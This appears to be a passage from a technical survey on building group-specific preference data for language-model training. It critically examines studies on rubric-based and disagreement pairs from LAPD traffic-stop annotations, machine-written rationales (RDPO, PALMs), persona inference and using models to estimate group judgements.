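There is also evidence for the concern about the judge's values. Pitis and colleagues gave judges the criterion "We are seeking bad examples" and told them to rate poor answers more highly. A judge that followed this criterion would mostly disagree with people's ordinary choices. UltraRM still agreed with 72% of the choices in Chatbot Arena, compared with 77% when it had no criterion. GPT-4 Turbo did better, agreeing with 39%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's failure to follow the reversed principles is further evidence. Newer judges may follow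 criteria more reliably, but if they don't, the groups most affected will be those whose values differ from the judge's usual preferences.

Written criteria do make judgements more consistent. People agree on about 65% of ordinary comparisons, whereas the researchers who checked RPR agreed with 97% of its labels when they had a criterion. Part of this gap arises because GPT-4 Turbo had already removed the ambiguous cases, but stating the criterion also removes one source of disagreement, since annotators no longer have to guess what the question means.

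The stronger defence of written criteria is that people can inspect them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that the public can read and debate a constitution far more easily than the individual choices of crowd workers. If the second group says that a criterion misrepresents it, the developer can rewrite the criterion and have the judge relabel the same answers, whereas a set of choices alone would give the group no criterion to correct.

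Inspection works best when the developer also checks the labels against the group's judgement. Members can label a few hundred pairs twice, first by overall preference and then by the criterion. If the judge agrees with 90% of their choices under the criterion, but those choices match only 70% of their overall ones, the judge is applying the criterion well but the criterion omits something that matters to the group. If the figures are reversed, the criterion reflects members' preferences well and the developer needs a better judge.

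## Building preference pairs from annotators' own reasons

Criteria describe what a group generally wants, but they may leave out details its members notice in a particular case. Annotators' rationales can supply those details. A developer can use a person's own reason as the chosen text and a reason that misrepresents how that person judged as the rejected text. Golazizian and colleagues did this in their study of respect in Los Angeles traffic stops. They also tried a simpler method that pairs one annotator's judgement with another's.

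The prompt contains the transcript of a stop and a short description of one annotator, and the model must produce the rating and reason that annotator would give, rather than answer a user's question. Because the rating is part of the output, a group's tendency to rate high or low matters here, although it cancels out when people compare two replies.

### Twenty-seven annotators in three groups

The footage came from cameras worn by Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) officers. In an account for the University of Southern California, Key says the wider project aims to find out what makes a stop feel respectful, so that AI tools can help improve safety, accountability and the treatment of drivers. The dataset covers about 1,000 stops. Most began with a traffic violation, but many were tense. Officers handcuffed someone in more than a third of the stops and pointed a gun at someone in 40 of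 them.

The 27 annotators were Los Angeles residents. Five were police-affiliated, a label that also covers people whose relatives work or worked in law enforcement. Two were justice-system-impacted, which here means formerly incarcerated, and the other 20 had neither connection. The annotators rated how respectful the officer and the driver were, from 1 (very disrespectful) to 5 (very respectful), and explained their ratings in their own words, producing 1,362 annotations. They worked at police headquarters because the LAPD did not allow the raw video to leave the building.

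Golazizian and colleagues used a mixed-effects regression to estimate how much the groups differed, controlling for the annotators' age, race and gender, and for how they perceived the officer, the driver and the car. The table shows how many points higher each group rated people than the non-affiliated annotators did, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Group | Ratings of officers | Ratings of drivers |
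|---|---|---|
| Police-affiliated | +0.53 (0.14 to 0.91) | +0.84 (0.20 to 1.47) |
| Justice-system-impacted | +0.55 (0.21 to 0.90) | +0.17 (−0.46 to 0.81) |

Contrary to what many people would expect, the former prisoners among these annotators did not judge officers harshly, and the annotators with police ties did not judge drivers harshly. A developer who had written the groups' criteria from common assumptions, or asked a language model to imagine their views, could easily have got the direction of the difference wrong.

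The result for former prisoners still comes from two people. Their confidence interval for officers is slightly narrower than that of the five police-affiliated annotators, although a smaller group should normally give a less certain estimate. The regression is therefore probably a more reliable description of these two people's ratings than of former prisoners' ratings in general.

### Whether the reasons fit the ratings

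Pairs built from reasons are useful only if the reasons are related to the judgements. To check this, Golazizian and colleagues had five language models predict the ratings from the reasons. Some annotators had written things like "I rated the officer's respect a 4", so the researchers first masked every mention of a rating. Each prompt included five examples, and the researchers repeated the test five times with different examples.

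The models predicted about 60% of ratings correctly and usually missed the rest by one step on the scale. The most accurate, Llama 3.3 70B, was off by an average of 0.40 points for officers and 0.42 for drivers. The least accurate, gpt-oss-20b, was off by 0.55 and 0.53. Masking the mentions of ratings made the test harder, as expected. Without masking, the smaller Llama model was right 66% of the time.

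Two reasons in the researchers' prompts suggest why the models did not do better. One annotator called a stop very routine and the officer "a professional", and rated the officer very respectful. Another reason describes an officer as professional and extremely helpful, but the rating was only "respectful". People use the same words for different ratings, which is one argument for telling the model who is judging.

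An annotator's reason can be consistent with a rating without fully explaining it. Annotators rated officers 1.36 points lower when they perceived a foreign accent, a difference more than twice as large as either group effect on officers' ratings. Few people would write that they marked an officer down for an accent, and some may not know that it influenced them. Pairs built from their reasons would leave this influence out of the explanations, but the ratings stored with them would still reflect it.

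### Turning a reason into a list of elements

To compare what people's reasons say, Golazizian and colleagues wrote a rubric of things a reason might mention. Comparing the wording would be a poor test of agreement, because two people can make the same point in different words. The researchers drew on LAPD training materials, extensive fieldwork and research on procedural justice, the idea that people judge an authority by how fairly it treats them as well as by what it decides.

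The judge model's instructions for officers list 35 elements under four headings:

| Heading | Respectful elements include | Disrespectful elements include |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | Warmth, empathy, apology or thanks | Lack of empathy, insults, needless escalation |
| Professional | Greeting, introduction, composure | Opening with an order, sarcasm or slang |
| Communicative | Explaining the stop, asking for the driver's account | Giving no explanation, interrupting |
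| Context | None | None |

The context heading covers things that might excuse an officer's behaviour, such as a driver who makes threats or hides their hands. These elements count as neither respectful nor disrespectful. The rubric for drivers has the same headings but different elements, such as cooperation and honesty.

The judge model is given a reason and answers "yes" or "no" for each element, depending on whether the reason mentions it. It does not assess whether the officer was actually warm or explained the stop. Its instructions are slightly inconsistent. It is told to check whether a reason refers to an element "either explicitly or implicitly", but also to answer "yes" only for an explicit mention. A reason that says only that the officer was polite throughout could therefore get either answer for warmth, depending on which instruction the model follows.

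Once the judge has marked two reasons, the overlap between them can be scored. Let $A$ be the set of elements in the annotator's reason and $M$ the set in the model's reason. The vertical bars count the elements in a set, and $A \cap M$ contains the elements that appear in both:

$$P = \frac{|A \cap M|}{|M|} \qquad R = \frac{|A \cap M|}{|A|} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,|A \cap M|}{|A|+|M|}$$

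Precision, $P$, is the share of the model's points that the annotator also made. Recall, $R$, is the share of the annotator's points that the model found. A model could get high precision by making only one safe point, or high recall by mentioning everything in the rubric. F1 combines them and is high only when both are high.

### How the rubric produces 10,612 pairs

The construction has four steps.

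1. Each annotator's reason, with its rating, goes into the pool of chosen texts. A language model then writes three paraphrases that keep the same meaning, rating and rubric elements, so each reason supplies four chosen texts.
2. A language model writes candidate reasons for the same stop and annotator. This is either the model that the researchers are training, after SFT on the annotations, or a larger one with no training on the task.
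3. The judge marks the elements in each candidate. A candidate can serve as a rejected text if its precision is below 0.5, its recall is below 0.5, or it mentions an officer's warmth or empathy when the annotator's reason does not.
4. Each chosen text forms up to five pairs with randomly drawn rejected texts. The chosen text's F1 must be at least 0.2 higher than the rejected one's.

The result was 10,612 pairs. The rejected texts had an average precision of 0.41 and recall of 0.51, while the paraphrases had nearly perfect F1.

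The pairs far outnumber the human judgements behind them. If they came only from the 80% of the data reserved for training, about 1,090 annotations produced nearly ten pairs each. Paraphrases teach the model that wording matters less than content, but they add no new opinions. If an annotator's reason omits something important, all three paraphrases omit it too.

The rule about warmth and empathy is meant to counter language models' tendency to write generic and overly positive reasons. Such mistakes also arise here because the annotators worked with video, while the model reads only a transcript. One of the rubric's examples of warmth is an officer who "smiled and used a polite tone". The transcript doesn't show a smile, so the model has to guess at warmth from the words, and polite words are common even in tense stops.

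Golazizian and colleagues tried several settings, and the final ones, given in an appendix, are narrower than the aims in the main text. They write that the pairs should also help the model capture signs of disrespect, which are rare but important, but the appendix has no special rule for candidates that miss them. A candidate that overlooks an insult counts as a failure only if the omission brings its recall below 0.5.

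### A worked example

Suppose an annotator writes that the officer greeted the driver and explained the stop but showed no understanding when the driver became upset. The judge marks three elements: greeting, explanation and lack of empathy. The model, given the same stop and this annotator's description, writes that the officer greeted the driver, explained the stop, was friendly and understood how the driver felt. The judge marks four elements:

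| Element | Annotator's reason | Model's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation | Yes | Yes |
| Lack of empathy | Yes | No |
| Warmth | No | Yes |
| Empathy | No | Yes |

Two of the model's four points match the annotator's, so precision is 0.50. The annotator made three points, so recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.57. Neither precision nor recall is below 0.5, so those rules alone would not make the model's text eligible for rejection, but its false mentions of warmth and empathy do. The annotator's reason has an F1 of 1 because it matches itself, so the gap is 0.43 and the two texts can form a pair. DPO then raises the probability of the annotator's reason and lowers that of the model's text.

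Other candidates for the same stop would fare differently:

| Elements in the model's reason | Precision | Recall | F1 | Eligible for rejection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | Yes, for low recall |
| Greeting, explanation, introduction, composure, apology | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 | Yes, for low precision |
| Greeting, explanation | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | No |
| Greeting, explanation, lack of empathy, introduction | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | No |

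The reason that mentions only the greeting and the explanation is the most concerning. It passes every test, even though it leaves out the annotator's one criticism and makes the stop sound entirely respectful. A developer who wants to preserve criticism could add a rule that rejects any candidate that omits a disrespectful element the annotator mentioned.

The example also shows that a claim can count as "false" only because the annotator didn't mention it. She said that the officer lacked empathy, so a claim of empathy contradicts her. But she said nothing about warmth, and she may have found the officer friendly without thinking it worth mentioning. People who write one or two sentences leave out much of what they noticed, and the method treats everything they left out as something the model should not have said. A model trained this way therefore partly learns how much each annotator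 tends to write.

Matching elements don't guarantee matching content either. If the annotator praised the officer for explaining a search and the model praised him for explaining a fine, the judge would mark "explanation" in both. The model could even invent the fine and still get full credit, because the judge compares the two reasons without checking them against the transcript.

### Pairs made from disagreement

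The simpler method needs no rubric. Golazizian and colleagues take an annotator's rating and reason as the chosen text, and reject the ratings and reasons that other annotators gave for the same stop. If $n$ people judged a stop, it yields $n(n-1)$ pairs, because each person's judgement is chosen once against each of the others. Three annotators would give six pairs. In an invented case, their judgements of an officer might be:

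| Annotator | Rating | Points in the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, police-affiliated | 4 | Greeting, composure |
| Ben, non-affiliated | 2 | Interrupting, lack of explanation |
| Carla, non-affiliated | 4 | Greeting, explanation |

When the prompt describes Ana, her judgement is the chosen response and Ben's is the rejected one. The labels swap when the prompt describes Ben. If police-affiliated people generally judge officers as Ana does, the pairs teach the model something about how that group judges officers.

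Ben and Carla also form two pairs, although they belong to the same group. If the prompt named only the group, these pairs would have the same input and opposite labels, and the best the model could do would be to treat the two judgements as equally likely. The researchers' prompts also give each annotator's age, race and gender, so the model can tell Ben and Carla apart. But those attributes did not predict ratings in the regression. The model could therefore learn that men of Ben's age dislike interruptions, even though the only evidence is Ben's own dislike of them.

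Such pairs may be common. If every annotator judged the same number of randomly assigned stops, about 57% of disagreement pairs would contrast two people from the same group, because 20 of the 27 annotators were non-affiliated. For a non-affiliated annotator, about 73% of the rejected judgements would come from other non-affiliated people. For a police-affiliated annotator, about 15% would come from other police-affiliated people. The actual assignments may have been different, but the smaller groups would still be contrasted mostly with people from other groups.

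Ana and Carla gave the same rating for partly different reasons. Both may be right, since an officer can greet a driver, stay composed and explain the stop. But training on the disagreement pairs lowers the probability of Carla's reason when the prompt describes Ana. Rubric pairs avoid this problem because they never use a person's reason as the rejected text. They train the model to avoid what the rubric counts as errors in its own output, and the model learns how Ana and Ben differ only from their descriptions and chosen reasons.

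DPO also learns different things from pairs with equal and unequal ratings. The model writes the rating $k$ first and the reason $\rho$ after it, so the change in an answer's probability splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(k,\rho\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(k,\rho\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(k\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(k\mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\rho\mid x,k)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\rho\mid x,k)}$$

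DPO compares this quantity for the chosen and rejected texts. Ana and Carla both gave a 4, so the rating term cancels and their pair trains the model only on reasons. Ana and Ben gave different ratings, so their pair also pushes the model towards a 4 for her and a 2 for him. Disagreement pairs should therefore help most with ratings when people's ratings often differ. Rubric pairs help with ratings only when the model's rejected text happens to include a wrong rating, because texts are rejected based only on their reasons.

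### Results for each group

Golazizian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in several ways. Without this training, the model did poorly on ratings and reasons. DPO alone did not help consistently. SFT on the annotators' own ratings and reasons improved it substantially, and DPO after SFT added a small further gain.

The table shows how the results changed when the researchers added DPO to SFT. Rating error is the average distance, in points, from the annotator's rating.

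| Annotators | Person judged | Pairs used for DPO | F1 of reasons | Rating error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Officer | Rubric | 65.3% → 67.4% | About the same |
| All | Driver | Rubric | 68.1% → 69.9% | About the same |
| Justice-system-impacted | Officer | Rubric | 78.0% → 80.4% | No improvement on 0.35 |
| Justice-system-impacted | Driver | Rubric | 69.7% → 73.2% | 0.40 after DPO |
| Police-affiliated | Officer | Rubric | 60.0% → 60.8% | 0.74 → 0.70 |
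| Police-affiliated | Driver | Disagreement | 73% → 76% | 0.50 → 0.46 |
| Non-affiliated | Officer | Rubric | 64.0% → 66.4% | 0.57 → 0.64 |
| Non-affiliated | Driver | Rubric | Improved | Improved |

Rubric pairs gave the best reasons overall for both officers and drivers, but two results complicate the case for them. One is that disagreement pairs improved both measures for police-affiliated annotators judging drivers. The regression also found the largest difference between groups in this case, at 0.84 points, and most of this group's disagreement pairs probably contrasted its members with outsiders. Disagreement pairs may therefore work well when a group judges differently from others and most of its rejected texts come from other groups, though this explanation rests on a single case.

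The other complication is that for non-affiliated annotators judging officers, the model trained on rubric pairs predicted ratings less accurately than SFT alone. The abstract says that the approach improved both ratings and reasons in all three groups, which may be true compared with an untrained model but isn't true of these ratings compared with SFT. For the same group judging drivers, training on rubric pairs improved on SFT. The resulting model's ratings were also clearly better than those of an untrained model with a suitable prompt, but its reasons were not.

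The evidence is weak for the researchers' conclusion that the gains were largest for justice-system-impacted annotators. For judgments of officers, the F1 of this group's reasons rose by 2.4 percentage points, the same as for the non-affiliated group. For judgments of drivers, it rose by 3.5 points, compared with 3 for police-affiliated annotators with a model trained on disagreement pairs.

A gain of about two percentage points is also small in practice. In the worked example, removing the false mention of empathy would raise the model's F1 from 0.57 to 0.67. If every reason were like that one, correcting a single false element in about a fifth of them would produce the overall gain for officers.

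### What could explain the gains besides perspective

The researchers used the same rubric and judge to build the rubric pairs and to score the results. Any systematic error in the judge, such as scoring politeness as warmth, would affect both. A model trained on rubric pairs could then raise its score by learning the judge's errors. SFT and disagreement pairs don't use the judge during training, so they don't have this advantage. The gain from disagreement pairs for police-affiliated annotators is therefore more convincing than an equal gain from rubric pairs would be.

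The judge marked almost the same elements in the paraphrases as in the original reasons, with a nearly perfect F1, so its marks are fairly stable when the wording changes. But stable marks can still be wrong, and the paraphrasing model was given the judge's marks and told to preserve them. The test with masked ratings doesn't validate the marks either, because it shows that a model can infer a rating from a reason, which is a different skill from finding 35 separate elements in it. To validate the judge directly, people would have to mark the same elements by hand in a sample of reasons. Annotators from all three groups should take part, since they may disagree about what counts as warmth.

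Individual habits are another possible explanation. Golazizian and colleagues sensibly split the data by conversation, so no transcript appeared in both training and testing, but the same annotators did. With only 27 people, a combination of group, age, race and gender will often identify one person. The test therefore measures how well the model predicts familiar annotators on new stops. A developer who wants to represent a group needs to know how well the model predicts people whose annotations were not used in training, and could find out by leaving some annotators out of the training data.

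From transcripts alone, the model predicted the justice-system-impacted group's ratings of officers with an average error of 0.35 points. The best language model in the masking test had an error of 0.40 across all annotators, even though it was given the annotators' explanations. This comparison is rough because the two sets of ratings differ. Still, we would expect a low error like this if two people rated most stops similarly and gave similar reasons. The model would then need to learn two people's habits, which is much easier than learning the perspective of former prisoners.

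Chance could also account for some of the changes. Only about 136 annotations were left for testing across three groups, so the results for each group have wide margins of error. The researchers also trained with one random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, and sampled the model's answers at a temperature of 0.5, so a second run would have produced different reasons. The rating error for officers fell by 0.04 points in the police-affiliated group and rose by 0.07 in the non-affiliated group. Random variation could easily produce both changes.

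The researchers kept the version of each model with the lowest rating error on a separate validation set and did not select for F1, so the improvement in reasons did not come from picking the version that happened to write the best ones. They also chose the rejection rules after trying several alternatives, which is more of a concern because the winning settings may have suited these particular data.

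The experiment also does not show whether any of these pairs work better than pairs collected in the standard way. Every version of DPO used prompts that described the annotator, and the researchers did not train one on pooled judgements without those descriptions. The gains therefore show what DPO adds to SFT, but not what the groups' perspectives add to ordinary preference data. Other teams cannot easily run the missing comparison because, under their agreement with the LAPD, the researchers cannot release the video or the unredacted transcripts.

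### Using both methods elsewhere

A developer who has annotators' reasons can use both methods. Disagreement pairs are most useful when the two people belong to different groups, so the developer could leave out pairs from the same group and keep their differences for evaluation. It would also help to drop pairs in which two people gave the same rating for compatible reasons, because training on them teaches the model to avoid a reason that both people might accept.

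Rubric pairs need a different adjustment because the rule about warmth and empathy addresses one known mistake, and the mistakes may vary by group. The developer could have the judge mark the rubric elements in a sample of the model's reasons and a sample of each group's reasons, then compare how often each element appears. If warmth appears in 60% of the model's reasons for a group but only 20% of the members' reasons, a special rule makes sense. If interruptions appear rarely in the model's reasons but often in the members' reasons, the special rule should reject reasons that omit them.

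The same approach could work for the car-free streets example. The resident who preferred to keep access wrote that answer A "forgets people like my father". A rubric based on residents' reasons would include access for people who cannot walk far, and the judge would mark that element as present in her reason. If the model explains her choice by writing that answer B was clearer and more balanced, it omits her only point. Its recall is therefore zero, and its reason can be paired with hers as the rejected text.

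Training on such pairs would give the developer a model that predicts how residents judge answers and why. To get a chatbot that writes better answers for residents, the developer would have to use this model to label new pairs of replies. Golazizian and colleagues did not test that step. Any habits of a few annotators that the model had learned would carry over into its labels.

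## Using models to supply reasons or stand in for group members

Collecting reasons from annotators takes time, so developers sometimes use language models instead. They use the models for three kinds of task, which differ in how much human judgement remains in the data.

| Task | What the model receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a recorded choice | Two answers and a person's choice | A reason for the choice |
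| Infer who might have chosen differently | Two answers and a person's choice | A persona that would prefer the rejected answer |
| Simulate the choice | The answers and a description of a person or group | A choice or rating, sometimes with a reason |

In the car-free streets example, a model could explain why a resident chose B, describe a resident who would have chosen A, or guess what residents would choose when nobody has asked them.

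### Explaining a recorded choice

*Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) adds machine-written reasons to ordinary preference pairs. A language model is told which of two answers won and asked to explain why. The paper then extends the DPO loss to train a model on the explanation as well as the choice.

Their derivation starts with the probability that someone prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ and gives the reason $\rho$. This equals the probability of the preference multiplied by the probability of the reason given that preference. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which leads to the loss for rationale-DPO (RDPO):

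$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \gamma\log\pi_\theta(\rho\mid x,\, y_w\succ y_l)\right]$$

$\Delta$ is the gap inside $\sigma$ in ordinary DPO, and $\gamma$ sets how much the reason counts. The second term is higher when the model assigns a higher probability to the recorded reason, given the prompt, both answers and the choice.

With reasons added, the model needed fewer preference pairs. On the Orca dataset, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters trained with ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 pairs to win 60% of comparisons with its SFT version. With reasons, it needed about 3,000, and its win rate rose above 66% with more data. In most tests the same Mistral model had written the reasons, so the improvement didn't depend on knowledge from a stronger model.

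The content of the reasons mattered. When Just and colleagues shuffled the reasons, matching each with a different pair from its own, the resulting model won fewer than 1% of comparisons with the model trained on the original reasons. A model trained on reasons with reversed meanings won 10%.

But a relevant reason that agrees with the label may still not be the annotator's reason. Two answers differ in many ways, and the model-written reasons affect which differences the trained model learns from. On the Orca dataset, the model trained with reasons gave answers less than a fifth as long as those from ordinary DPO. Just and colleagues observed that answers became much shorter when the reasons mentioned conciseness. If the annotators had chosen those answers for their accuracy, training with these reasons would still have taught the model to be concise.

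The theory behind the method also favours stock reasons. Just and colleagues derive a limit on how much worse a trained model will do on new data than on its training data, and the limit is tighter when a reason contains little beyond what predicts the choice. In their tests, general reasons about qualities such as clarity helped the model learn faster than detailed ones did. But a resident's remark about her father's clinic is valuable to a developer because it contains something the choice alone doesn't reveal.

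### Reasons from five theories

Just and colleagues explained pooled choices without distinguishing between groups. *PALMs* (Dey, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses machine-written reasons to train a separate model for each of five countries: the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy. The training data come from Community Alignment and range from 92,348 pairs for France to 192,696 for India. The method has four steps.

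1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, receives an annotator's ethnicity, age band, gender, education and political leaning. It also receives the question, one answer, and a label that states whether the annotator chose that answer. It explains the label in four to six steps, using one psychological or cultural theory. It does this for five theories and for both answers in the pair.
2. The researchers fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on the chosen answers, with the annotator's profile in the prompt.
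3. They apply DPO with the matching reasons placed before each answer, but mask the reasons from the loss.
4. When the finished model has to predict a choice, it first writes a reason of its own. The researchers score only the choice.

The theories cover the Big Five personality traits, Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions (such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power), Shalom Schwartz's basic values (such as security and achievement), moral foundations (such as care and loyalty), and beliefs about the world (such as whether it is safe or dangerous).

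Masking means that the model reads the reason but gets no credit for reproducing it. If $\rho_w$ explains why the annotator chose $y_w$, and $\rho_l$ explains why the annotator rejected $y_l$, the gap inside the DPO loss becomes

$$\Delta = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,\rho_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x,\rho_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,\rho_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x,\rho_l)}$$

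RDPO, by contrast, trains the model to write the recorded reason. Dey, Joshi and colleagues argue that many reasons could fit the same choice, so training on the wording of one would teach the model an arbitrary explanation.

Even with masking, the text before each answer reveals the label, because Qwen wrote $\rho_w$ to justify a choice and $\rho_l$ to justify a rejection. A model could reduce the loss by raising the probability of answers that follow praise and lowering the probability of answers that follow criticism, regardless of the annotator's country or profile. This would help little at test time, when the model has to write the reason without being given the choice.

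In one published example, a left-leaning Hispanic man aged 18 to 34 compared two answers about keeping a routine with ADHD. He chose the one that recommended flexibility and short bursts of work over the one that recommended a fixed schedule. The reason supplied for his choice refers to his "likely preference for structured solutions" and connects the chosen answer with personal autonomy. The reasons given for the rejection are that the other answer is too rigid and that his cultural background "may value collective rather than individual achievement".

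The model therefore describes the same man as liking structure and independence when it has to explain a choice, and as disliking structure and leaning towards collectivism when it has to explain a rejection. The only evidence for either description is his profile and the label.

### What the theory-based reasons added

Dey, Joshi and colleagues compared training without reasons, with generic reasons, and with theory-based reasons. For the generic reasons, Qwen explained each choice using the annotator's background and opinions but no theory. The scores below measure how closely each model's simulated answers match those of people in the country. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and each score is an average over four tests, on personality, culture, values and morality. All the trained models had SFT before DPO, while Gemini-2.5-Flash had only the person's profile in its prompt.

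| Country | Gemini-2.5-Flash | DPO alone | DPO with generic reasons | DPO with theory-based reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 0.642 | 0.683 | 0.699 | 0.726 |
| India | 0.646 | 0.653 | 0.676 | 0.738 |
| Brazil | 0.592 | 0.588 | 0.600 | 0.618 |
| France | 0.634 | 0.613 | 0.632 | 0.647 |
| Italy | 0.643 | 0.590 | 0.610 | 0.703 |

Theory-based reasons gave the highest overall score in every country. On average, generic reasons raised the score by 0.018 over DPO alone, and theory-based reasons raised it by another 0.043. Most of that second gain came from India and Italy. In Brazil and France, the 95% intervals for the two kinds of reasons overlap.

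India's overall scores have wide intervals of nearly ±0.03, although the intervals for generic and theory-based reasons don't overlap. Its culture scores are much less certain because they rest on only 59 questions, compared with 1,169 for the United States. The culture score rises from 0.644 to 0.714, but each figure has an interval of about ±0.1.

Theory-based reasons didn't give the best results on every test. Generic reasons gave slightly better results on morality in India, Brazil and France, by 0.006 to 0.008. Gemini did better than the theory-based models on morality in Brazil and France, and on values in France. Nearly 90% of the theory-based models' average advantage over Gemini came from the culture test, in which GPT-4o judged open-ended answers.

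The theory-based reasons also differ from the generic ones in both content and length. A generic reason has four to six steps, whereas a theory-based one has four to six steps for each of five theories. The models may have done better because they had more text to work with, and five generic reasons per answer would have been a fairer comparison. The theories also overlap with the tests. The personality test measures the same Big Five traits that the reasons discuss, and some of the largest gains were on this test, such as from 0.526 to 0.720 in Italy.

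PRISM provides better evidence because it contains choices by people who did not supply the training data. The theory-based models predicted 68.7% of preferences in the Brazilian data and 64.2% in the Indian data, while Gemini predicted 63.5% and 59.3%. Overlap between the reasons and the test is a less likely explanation for these gains of about five percentage points.

On PersonalizedRewardBench, another test of predicting preferences, the models trained on theory-based reasons scored 66.9%, and the original Llama model, which had no training for the task, scored 62.3%. The models trained on generic reasons scored 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though generic reasons had improved the country scores. A developer therefore can't assume that machine-written reasons are harmless.

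Dey, Joshi and colleagues also tested the models on 17 datasets from SimBench, a collection for testing simulations of human behaviour. They report that the theory-based models did best on 15, but their detailed results show 14. On four of the datasets, including a Latin American opinion survey, every model they tested did worse than random guessing.

### Who might have preferred the rejected answer

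A recorded choice shows what one person, or a majority, preferred. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) ask what kind of person might have chosen the other answer. They call this persona inference.

In the paper's main example, someone asks whether brownies are suitable for a school cake drive. The chosen answer says they would be a great contribution. The rejected answer also says yes, but adds that the brownies may need individual packaging. A language model infers that a person who prefers the chosen answer "values simplicity", while a person who prefers the rejected one is practical and wants to know about logistics. It infers both personas with the same procedure, with the two answers swapped.

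To check the personas, Balepur and colleagues gave GPT-4o each persona with the two answers and asked which answer that person would prefer. For personas written by Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o picked the intended answer 91% of the time. A doctoral student who rated 80 personas found those for rejected answers as plausible as the others but thought they described fewer people. These checks show that a persona fits an answer, but not that anyone who fits the description would choose that answer.

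The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B by putting each persona in the prompt and applying DPO to the original pair. At test time, they gave the same kind of persona to this model and to one trained by ordinary DPO. A judge model rated the persona-trained model's answer as better tailored in 43.4% of comparisons and the ordinary model's in 29.3%, with the rest tied.

The persona-trained model's advantage was largest for less common preferences. On BeaverTails questions, with personas inferred directly from the rejected answers, it beat the ordinary model 51.1% to 23.0%. With personas inferred from the chosen answers in an Anthropic dialogue dataset, the ordinary model won 39.5% to 32.6%, probably because ordinary DPO had already taught it the more popular preferences. Ten computer science students who wrote their own personas for 12 requests also rated the persona-trained model's answers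 as more personalised.

Balepur and colleagues got little benefit from training on the rejected answers and their inferred personas, so they left them out. Their result is a reason for caution about turning each persona into a second preference pair, with the rejected answer marked as chosen. Someone who cares about packaging may prefer the rejected brownie answer to the chosen one but still want a third answer more than either. The rejected answers also seemed to be worse on average, so training on them could have lowered the quality of the model's answers.

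For group-specific data, inferred personas are more useful as a source of questions to ask people. If residents mostly chose B, a model might suggest that someone who prefers A "values safe routes for children". The developer can then ask members of each group whether this matters to them, and add it to the criteria if it does.

The researchers told the models to infer interests and needs and to avoid traits such as race, but the trained model was still not safe to use with demographic personas. For the persona "The user is a black male", it produced a mnemonic for the word "venality" that associated it with dishonesty and "black snake charmers".

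### Estimating a group's judgement

If a developer asks a model how a group would judge an answer, the fair comparison is with what the developer could learn by asking a few people. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, treat both as estimates of the group's average judgement. When a developer averages $k$ estimates, the expected squared error is

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \mu^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}$$

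Here $\mu$ is the estimates' shared bias, $V$ is their variance, and $\gamma$ is now the correlation between their errors. A randomly chosen member's view is an unbiased estimate of the group's average, but members' views vary a lot. A model gives nearly the same estimate each time, so its error is mostly bias.

Suppose 80% of the second group of residents prefer B. If a choice of B counts as 1 and any other choice as 0, one resident's choice has a variance of 0.16, so the average of $k$ independent residents has an expected squared error of $0.16/k$. A model that always estimates 60% has a squared error of 0.04, the same as the average of four residents. Asking the model a thousand times leaves the error at 0.04, while averaging 16 residents reduces it to 0.01.

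Amin and colleagues found a similar trade-off in practice. At least 50 members of a gender group had judged whether each of 120 online comments was toxic. The researchers asked models and other people to estimate what share of the group would find each comment toxic. For women's judgements, one estimate from a good model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers. The models' estimates were also more accurate than those of individual people, including members of the group.

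This result is useful to a developer who can afford only one or two annotators per item, but it is a weak standard for group-specific data. The invented model above did as well as four residents even though its estimate was off by 20 percentage points. That estimate implies a Bradley-Terry score gap of 0.41 in favour of B, when the true gap is 1.39, so a developer who trained on it would lose most of the strength of the group's preference.

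A model can also estimate each group's average accurately but fail to distinguish between groups. If men and women agree on most comments, a model could give both groups the same estimates with little error. Amin and colleagues tested differences directly and found that human estimates captured the differences between men and non-binary people significantly better than most of the models did. On a second dataset, which had no human estimates for comparison, one model's error rose steadily as the groups became more specific and was generally higher for less common racial groups. Members of these groups are often the hardest to recruit, so developers may be most tempted to use a model for the groups it estimates least accurately.

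More reasoning didn't reliably help. When Amin and colleagues switched on models' built-in reasoning modes, the estimates for non-binary people became more biased. In their reasoning text, the models shifted from estimating how many people would call a comment toxic to judging whether it met a definition of toxicity. The researchers suggest that reasoning based on an outside framework may avoid this. The better results for theory-based reasons in PALMs are consistent with that explanation, but neither study tests it.

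### Personas that don't match the people

Developers can also ask a model to answer as a particular kind of person. Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, tested whether this changes the reasons a model gives as well as the labels it chooses. They gave three models 500 social media posts and 21 personas, each with one attribute, such as "Muslim" or "right-wing". The models had to classify each post as normal, offensive or hate speech, and list the words that supported the label.

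Of the 21 personas, 11 significantly improved Mistral-Medium's labels, but 16 made Qwen3-32B's labels significantly worse. No persona significantly improved any model's choice of supporting words, and several made it worse.

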